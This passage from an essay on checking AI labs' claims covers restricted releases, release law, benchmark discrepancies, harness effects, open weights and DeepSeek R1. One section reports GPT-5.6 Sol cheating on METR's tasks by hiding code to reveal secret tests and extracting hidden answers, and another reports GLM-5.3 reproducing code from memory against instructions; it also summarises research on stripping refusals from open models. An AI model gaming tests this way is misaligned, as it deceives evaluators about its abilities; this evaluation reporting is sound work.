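Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and that the company wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it did not put on general sale. The company says its safety policy did not require the restriction.

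Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations. They could use Claude Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud services. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. One of the cloud services was Amazon's, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes a preview in a single region, northern Virginia, for organisations on an initial list.

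Access limited to selected partners is better evidence than a system card but worse than a public API. Anthropic's partners included Google and Microsoft, which build rival models and employ many security experts, so they would soon have noticed if the model was weak. But Anthropic chose the partners, and the terms let them check only the claims about cybersecurity. A partner with free access to a model that its competitors can't get also has little reason to complain about it in public.

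People without access to Mythos Preview could check some of its output. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. The makers can confirm a flaw by reproducing it, but a count of real flaws doesn't show how many false alarms the model also raised.

A lab that calls its own model "too dangerous to release" is also flattering its own work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, took the claim seriously. The restriction alone is weak evidence that the model is capable, because a lab loses almost nothing by withholding a mediocre one. Anthropic also let competitors try the model, which is better evidence.

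Most outsiders waited about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which is the same model with looser safeguards according to mythos.one, to vetted organisations.

Other limited releases last only days. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a small set of organisations first and said that paying ChatGPT users, API customers and two cloud services would get it "over the coming days". Such a model has at least two plausible release dates, and anyone plotting progress over time has to pick one.

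### Where the law draws the line

Two recent laws had to define release, because some of a lab's duties begin with it.

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

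*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

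The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets "placing on the market" broadly. The phrase covers models offered through APIs, downloads, cloud services and apps. It also covers models a lab uses only internally, if the internal processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. Freshfields, a law firm, lists an API, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app as separate examples from the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

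On a plain reading, the two laws treat the common cases as follows:

| Situation | "Deploy" in California | "Placing on the market" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Public API or web product | Yes | Yes, if the lab offers it in the EU |
| Selected partners use the model in their work | Yes | Yes, if the lab supplies it commercially in the EU |
| An outside group evaluates it | No | Probably not |
| Only the lab's staff use it | No | Usually not, but sometimes yes |

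Mythos Preview therefore seems to have counted as deployed in California, even though the public couldn't use it. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts probably didn't count as deployed when the manuscripts appeared, because publishing a model's output doesn't make the model available.

In California, a developer has to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They also send a state office summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may therefore know about a risk from an unreleased model when nobody else outside the lab does.

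SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban discourages labs from lying about these risks, but it doesn't cover exaggerated claims about mathematics or coding. Neither law requires labs to publish general benchmark scores.

### Outsiders choose the questions

With access, outsiders can ask what the lab didn't.

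Suppose a lab reports that its model completes 90% of the tasks on a coding benchmark. A company tries the model on 50 of its own tasks, and the model completes 30. With so few tasks, the true rate for this kind of work could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, but 90% is very unlikely. The lab's figure may still be correct. The company's tasks may be harder, or the benchmark's answers may have leaked into the training data. In either case, the company could not have learned from the benchmark how well the model performs on its own tasks.

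Thousands of customers run informal tests like this. A few organisations test models systematically, and labs often let them start before the release, though they may not have long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures, which miclchen researched using Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another testing group, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because designing the experiments would have taken too long. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks.

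Testers who work with a lab can see things that API customers can't. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer.

In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Outsiders who use only the API have much less access to the model, but they can publish unfavorable results without anyone's approval.

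### Why o3's scores fell

The best-known discrepancy between a lab's announcement and later tests involves o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it in April 2025.

| Test | Announced version, December 2024 | Released version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% or 87.5% | About 53% |

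FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The higher of the two ARC scores from December took about 172 times as much computing power as the lower.

At least three things had changed between OpenAI's original statement about o3's performance and Epoch's April result, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the model performed worse than OpenAI had stated. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported it that way, which is a natural reading.

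The first difference was computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it did far more calculation per question than usual. Most people remembered only that score, but according to Dataconomy (2025), the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower one, which matched what Epoch later found.

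The model had changed too. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, had tested the December version. It said the public o3 was a different model, "tuned for chat/product use". It also said every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also described the released model as more optimised for speed and real-world use.

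Epoch had also changed the problems. OpenAI's December score may have come from an earlier set of 180, whereas Epoch used a newer set of 290. If the newer set contained all the old problems, adding harder ones could explain only some of the fall. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 solutions, so the December system would have scored at least 15.5% (45/290) on the newer set even if it had failed every added problem. Epoch measured about 10%, or 29 solutions.

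The lower score in OpenAI's own December results suggests that computing power explains most of the difference on FrontierMath. Outsiders couldn't confirm this by experiment because OpenAI sold neither the December model with ordinary settings nor the April model with December's computing power.

There is no sign here that OpenAI invented the 25.2% figure. It was evidence that some version of o3 could solve a quarter of those problems at some price, which was impressive at the time, but it was a poor guide to what customers could buy four months later.

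FrontierMath was less independent than most readers assumed in December. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see both problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the results. The Decoder reported that contributors and readers learned of the funding only around the time of the record score. The holdout set is more trustworthy than the rest because OpenAI had the other answers, although that doesn't mean it trained on them.

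Keeping a benchmark's problems secret protects it from leaks, but it also stops readers from judging what a score means. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some of the problems were unexpectedly simple for AI. A rise from 30% to 60% might therefore mean that a model had begun to reason like a researcher, or only that it had solved more of the easy ones. According to the post, the only way to tell was to wait for the release and try a few problems personally.

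### One model, two harnesses

By 2026 testers could get very different scores from the same model on the same day.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, preferably in few moves. ARC Prize first tested the games on ordinary people, who could solve all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

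OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low initial score to the harness, the software ARC Prize used to run the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and a few short notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two API settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

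When Astra launched in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores, at several levels of reasoning effort:

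| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run on the Standard harness.

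OpenAI argues that the memory settings match how people use its models, and a customer deciding whether to buy would agree. ARC Prize wants to compare companies on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the simple interface. The two sides want to know different things, so neither is wrong. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. That is still a very large gain for two models released less than three months apart, so the harness can't account for all of Astra's lead.

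ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

### A model that cheats

A harness can also leave openings for a model to cheat, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the test plainly. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the time horizon.

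GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to score those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
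|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule can greatly change the measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the model succeeds in three of six (50%), which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours. METR has few very long tasks, so a handful of attempts can move the whole curve.

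METR normally counts cheating as failure. This probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates it, since stealing the answer to a programming task doesn't show that the model can write the program. METR also thinks the wording of the task and the harness's prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so another tester might get a different rate from the same model.

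METR had unusually deep access for an outside tester, but it did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It had to rely instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research.

### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Once a model is on the market, outsiders can also see whether people want it. A hit product is not necessarily evidence of a research breakthrough, as the most successful AI product so far shows.

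In January 2022 Google researchers posted a paper on LaMDA, a family of language models built for conversation. The largest had 137 billion weights. Google had shown LaMDA at its annual conference the year before but did not release the model to the general public. From August 2022 Google let small groups of people try a few narrow demonstrations in an app.

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on November 30, 2022, with a blog post instead of a paper. According to the post, OpenAI started from a model that had finished training early that year and used much the same method as for InstructGPT, which it had described in a paper that March. People rated or wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Programmers had been able to use similar models through OpenAI's API for months.

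The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release. It grew mainly because OpenAI offered a model suited to conversation through a free chat window, and most users had never talked to anything like it. Very little of the growth came from a new method or a large jump in ability.

In 2022, Google's and OpenAI's papers gave a better picture of their research than their products did. Google's products in mid-2022 did not show how advanced the company was, and six months later ChatGPT might have given the impression that OpenAI had just made a scientific breakthrough. Still, readers of the papers would hardly have predicted that ChatGPT would reach 100 million users.

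A company can have a good model and still be bad at making it useful, and the LaMDA paper couldn't show whether Google had that problem. In March 2023 Google released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and many users found it weaker than ChatGPT. The smaller model may have been the reason, or OpenAI may have been better at training a model to answer well. Getting better at that training is also a kind of progress, and it is easy to miss when no paper describes it.

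### What users and revenue measure

User counts measure how many people find a product worth opening at its current price and with its current marketing. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A weekly user might have asked for one recipe or spent forty hours writing software. Companies with popular products can also gain users by adding a model to something people already use, as Google can with its search engine.

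Revenue is harder to inflate, because customers have to think the product is worth paying for. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected the company to end that year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so this meant about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year, not $20 billion for the whole year. The figure combines subscriptions, API sales and business contracts. It depends on prices and salespeople as well as the models, and it leaves out what the company spends to earn it.

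Usage and revenue also don't always rise together. Anthropic's $100 million in free credits for Mythos Preview would have produced plenty of use without matching sales, and a lab that cuts its prices may gain customers while its revenue falls.

Both figures are better evidence of a useful product than of a research advance, since a cheaper or more convenient product can win customers without such an advance.

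Revenue may be more useful for predicting future progress than for measuring past progress. ChatGPT contained little new science, but Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI within two months of the launch. A lab with a popular product can buy more computing power, hire more researchers and later train a stronger model, even if it had no new ideas when the money came in.

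## Open-weight releases

If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025, anyone with enough computing power could still run it.

### What a download lets outsiders do

An open-weight release is a set of files. The largest hold the model's weights, and smaller ones describe how the weights fit together and how the model splits text into tokens. The lab or volunteers usually supply code to run the model.

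DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A common type of AI server has eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes, so R1 doesn't fit. Most people therefore use the largest open models through a hosting company. Smaller models can fit on consumer graphics cards. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of research on the subject, models of this size match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

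People who have the files can keep running the same model for as long as they like. They can also repeat a test exactly, although this takes care. Two testers can compare checksums (short codes calculated from a file) to confirm that they have the same weights, and then agree on the prompts and settings. Their results may still differ, because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, sent the same prompt to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the software responsible, which customers of a closed API can't do, all 1,000 answers were identical.

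Weights also let researchers run experiments on a model's internals, which they can't do with access only to its outputs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one direction, a pattern in its internal numbers, that largely controlled refusals. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

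The same experiment shows how easily outsiders can remove a lab's safeguards. This is dangerous, but it also helps testers measure abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. Testers can also retrain a model on the task they want to measure, which may reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. These requirements apply even to the phrase "open source weights".

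Programmers who want to change an ordinary program need its source code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that changing an AI system takes more, including the software that prepared the dataset and all the training data that the developer can legally share. A presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025) gives medical AI as a reason for exempting data that can't be shared, since a hospital can't publish its patients' records. The developer still has to describe the exempt data, but outsiders can't rebuild exactly the same model from a description alone.

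The OSPO Alliance counts OLMo, BLOOM and Falcon as open-source AI, but not Llama, Mixtral or Granite. The models that qualify tend to be weaker. For example, Falcon-40B scores about 104 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which came out two months earlier.

The licence usually doesn't matter for judging a lab's progress, but not having the training data is a serious problem. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory. A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions.

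In one test, Irregular had not forbidden the model to reproduce code from memory, so the model broke no rules by doing so. In separate tests Irregular did forbid it, and the model repeatedly did it anyway. Outsiders could discover the problem by studying how the model worked, but they couldn't look up which programs Zhipu had used in training.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, as downloadable weights, a technical report, an API and a free app. A peer-reviewed paper followed in September, and each of these gave outsiders something the others hadn't.

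| Form | What it added |
|---|---|
| Technical report | The training method, and two approaches that failed |
| Weights | A way to compare R1 with the model it started from, and to run it without DeepSeek |
| API | The price at which DeepSeek would sell R1's answers |
| App | How many people wanted to use it |
| *Nature* paper | The cost of the last stage of training, more detail on the data, and reviewers' questions with DeepSeek's replies |

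The report explained how DeepSeek trained a model to reason without showing it worked examples. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model it had published in December, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the basic rule, which gave a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0.

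Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper, give the details. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training method compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

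With this method, R1-Zero, an early version of R1, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Its answers also grew longer during training, and it began to stop and correct itself. Guo and colleagues call one such case an "aha moment".

Other researchers could check DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero's training because the company had released the weights of both R1-Zero and V3-Base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that V3-Base already produced "aha moments" before the training began. They also found that the training formula favoured longer wrong answers, so some of the growth in answer length may not have come from better reasoning. These findings don't undermine R1's scores, but they suggest that the training strengthened an ability the base model already had more than it created a new one.

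Several groups tried to repeat the method. For less than $30, a team at Berkeley got a small model to check its own work in a number game. Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the training code and data, which DeepSeek had not released. Guo and colleagues still provide only samples of the data. These efforts showed that the general method worked on small models, but they couldn't confirm that DeepSeek had described its own training accurately or completely.

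Some of the replications were also weaker evidence than they looked, because many teams started from Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards rarely helped models from other families. A team that had tried only Qwen could easily have credited its method with an improvement that almost any training would have produced.

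According to Epoch, DeepSeek charged about a thirtieth as much for R1 through its API as OpenAI charged for o1, its closest rival. A company can sell below cost to attract customers, so the low price didn't prove that R1 was cheap to run. But because R1's weights were open, other companies could host it themselves and find out what it cost, which they couldn't do with o1.

DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps by January 27. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by about $589 billion, as investors worried that labs would need fewer of its chips. The weights and the report had already been public for a week, and DeepSeek had published its low estimate of V3's cost a month before. The app's popularity and the press coverage probably alarmed investors more than any new technical evidence did. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next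 day.

### What R1 cost

The supplement by Guo and colleagues (2025) gives the cost of training R1 as $294,000. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

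The $294,000 that made headlines leaves out the cost of training the base model, V3. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 put that at $5.6 million, for about 2.79 million processor hours at the same price of $2 an hour. The headline figure is only 5% of the combined cost of about $5.9 million. That total excludes salaries, the price of the chips, and earlier research, such as the experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion weights, which the supplement mentions without giving their cost.

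Outsiders can't see DeepSeek's bills, but they can check whether the V3 figure is plausible. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Together, these figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, matching the figure in Epoch AI's table of models. Divided by the processor hours DeepSeek reported, this is around a third of the chip's advertised speed at standard precision, which is normal for a large training run. Anyone can confirm the 37 billion from the download. The token count comes from DeepSeek, so this check would reveal a large exaggeration but not a small one.

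### Llama 4 Maverick

A lab can publish one model's weights but advertise a different model's scores. On the website LMArena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced an LMArena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. In the announcement, Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it didn't write like the version on LMArena, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

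LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the company had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

Meta's rating reflected voters' preference for the experimental version's answers, but it didn't apply to the model that people could download. As with Sakana's kernels, outsiders caught the problem within days because they had more to examine than the announcement.

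*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem. LMArena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the highest of many ratings inflates the result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points (the standard deviation). The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. This would add only about three percentage points to a model's expected share of the votes, but it can move the model up several places on the leaderboard when many models have similar ratings.

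LMArena replied that testing more versions than a competitor doesn't mean the competitor has been treated unfairly. That may be true, since the companies could all ask for more tests, but readers can't interpret the one rating a lab published without knowing how many versions it tried.

### What hosting companies actually run

Even when a lab releases the right weights, the model a customer uses may differ from the one released. Hosting companies sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and they can also get the settings wrong.

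Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this from the answers alone. They collected answers to the same prompts from a hosting company and from a copy of the official weights, and scored how similar the answers were to each other. Their measure, in simplified form, is:

difference = similarity within the host's answers + similarity within the official answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

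If both sets come from the same model, the host's answers resemble the official ones as much as they resemble one another, and the result is close to zero. Gao and colleagues then calculated how often a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance. About ten answers per prompt were enough to detect most of the changes they tested.

*Model Equality Testing* compared 31 hosted versions of four Llama models with Meta's released weights in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed. If all 31 had been faithful copies, a test with the usual 5% error rate would have flagged only one or two on average. The test can't show whether the altered versions were worse, since a host could have improved a model.

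In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used the 2025 AIME problems to compare the quality of answers from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b across hosts. The model scored 93.3% on several hosts but only 80% on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft traced the low score to old software that ignored the customer's setting for reasoning effort.

Anyone who reads that an open model failed a test should check where the tester ran it, because the host may have caused the poor result. Repeating the test on the official weights can show whether it did.

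### Does a strong open model show a strong lab?

Publishing a model's weights rules out the simplest false claim, that the lab has a model when it doesn't, but it is much harder to establish how much of the model's ability came from the lab's own research.

The lab may have trained its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights in two ways. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME when trained by trial and error, and 72.6% when trained on answers from R1. A lab that secretly used a stronger model's answers might therefore look far more capable than its own research would have made it.

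Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train R1. In the supplement to its R1 paper, DeepSeek says that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It concedes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly, but says that it didn't deliberately include such data in the final phase of pretraining.

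Without the training data, outsiders can't verify whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's answers. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, couldn't rule it out, but he thought other labs' replications had shown that DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying. Other researchers also found the method useful, and DeepSeek would have had no such method to share if it had merely copied OpenAI's answers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 that applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) to language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another".

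In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't verify this because only Anthropic has the account records, and they can't verify what DeepSeek says about its data either.

Copying better explains a model that comes close to the frontier than one that moves past it. A student model can occasionally beat its teacher, but a lab that sets a clear record on new problems must have added something of its own.

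A lab can also start from somebody else's base model. The six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1 use base models from Alibaba and Meta, as DeepSeek makes clear in their names. Other developers have been less open. In 2024 a small team connected with Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that could read images. Both Llama3-V and MiniCPM, a similar model, were available to download, so MiniCPM's Chinese makers could compare them. They noticed that Llama3-V made the same mistakes as MiniCPM and could read characters from ancient bamboo strips that they had scanned and labelled themselves. The Llama3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

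Open-weight releases can also lead people to underestimate a lab that keeps its best model closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and two days later released GPT-5, which is available only through its own products and partners. The models score 141 and 150 on Epoch's index, so someone who judged OpenAI by its open weights would have put it far behind where it was. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but has offered Qwen3-Max only through an API. A lab's open models therefore show the minimum it can build, which may be well below its best if it also sells closed models.

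### How far open models lag behind

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. Its next estimate, for January 1 to May 28, 2026, was four months.

Epoch calculates the lag for each day. It takes the open model with the highest score on its index so far and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since then, so it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch then averages the daily lags over the whole period.

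The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by the scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind at release. But both scores are uncertain, so Epoch draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each one. It counts an open model as having caught up even if it wins in only 5% of the samples.

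Epoch AI says the lag would be six months instead of four if it required the open model to have the higher score. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, which suggests a similar lag of roughly seven months, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The increase from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind. The first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. Epoch also revises its index as new results come in. In October 2025, Epoch compared the average gap at the time, 7 points, to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but in its May 2026 table those two models are less than 3 points apart.

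Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune more aggressively to the public tests. The leading closed labs also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model that outsiders haven't tested enough. On the other hand, Epoch tested some of the open models through hosting companies, and any errors those companies introduced would have made the models look further behind than they were.

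Open models may lag further in some fields than in others. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber capabilities, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap was also about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

Government testers have reached similar conclusions about cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier version from June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short, narrow tasks, and was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months, so by its tests open models were catching up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the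 most capable open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A lag of four to seven months may reassure closed labs but alarm people who defend computer networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare, because open models are cheap to run and nobody controls who uses them.

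But the lag only measures the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched. It doesn't predict when open models will match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. In June, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, so its lag of four to seven months would have been the same however large the jumps were.

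## What delay and silence show

Epoch can rank only models that outsiders have tested, so a lab that has released nothing has no score at all. People who want to judge such a lab often argue from its silence:

1. Labs that make advances disclose them.
2. This lab has disclosed nothing.
3. So this lab has probably made no advance.

Some labs with advances keep quiet, so the conclusion can't be certain. Its strength again depends on the likelihood ratio, here how often labs with advances keep quiet compared with how often labs with nothing to show do.

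### How much silence lowers the odds

In the invented example, 20 of 100 labs had an advance. Of those 20, 60% wrote a post announcing an advance, as did 30% of the other 80, so 40% of the labs with an advance and 70% of those without one stayed silent. In a second invented group, 100 labs promised at the outset to show nothing, and 90% of those with an advance and 95% of those without one stayed silent.

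| Labs | Silent, with an advance | Silent, without one | Chance of an advance, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 8 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 8/64, or 12.5% |
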